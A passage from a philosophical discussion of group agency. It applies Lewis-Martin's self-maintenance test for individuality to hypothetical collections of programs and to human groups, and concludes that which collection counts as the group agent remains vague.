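None of this makes it vague what exists. The number of tall people in a room can be vague even when there are exactly twenty people in it, because the only doubt is about which of them are tall. Likewise, the hundred programs in S50 make up a collection whose members and organisation anyone can look up. This collective plainly exists, but it is unclear whether it is an agent. The six candidates in the joining series also all exist, but it is vague which of them "the group agent" refers to.

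### Groups that keep themselves going

In *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, Lewis-Martin (2022) proposes a test that might single out one candidate. He argues that an agent has to be an individual, distinct from its surroundings, and that it becomes an individual by keeping itself going. Its processes must sustain one another, and each must run down without the support of the others. A plant's roots, stem and leaves pass this test. The sun isn't part of the plant, because the plant needs it but does nothing to sustain it.

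Two people who paint their house together fail the test, because if one gets hurt the other can carry on. If they run a painting company where one finds customers and the other paints, they may pass, since neither job can continue for long without the other. Unlike List and Pettit, Lewis-Martin also counts the human chain on the beach as a group agent, because the chain lasts only as long as its members hold on to one another.

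The test removes most of the candidates in J50. A collection of forty-nine programs leaves out one that both supports the others and depends on them. That program belongs inside the system, unlike the sun, so the best candidate is the collection of all fifty.

This assumes that the fifty need one another. If forty-nine could carry on as well without the fiftieth, they would resemble the two people painting their house, and on a strict reading no collection would pass. Lewis-Martin seems to read the test less strictly. He says that if someone refuses to join the human chain, the group is "different in character" but doesn't necessarily collapse. On this reading, a group can pass without needing every member, and it is vague how much its members must depend on one another.

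It is also unclear who is inside the system. Lewis-Martin treats a firm's customers as part of its surroundings, but he includes students when he describes how a university's processes sustain one another. A village's only shop depends on its customers, and they may depend on it as much as students depend on their university.

The test gives no definite answer for the five half-joined programs. Each supports the group and relies on it for about half of its work, so all six candidates remain. S50 as a whole is in a similar position, because if its common procedure broke down, every program would lose half its decisions but still make the rest.
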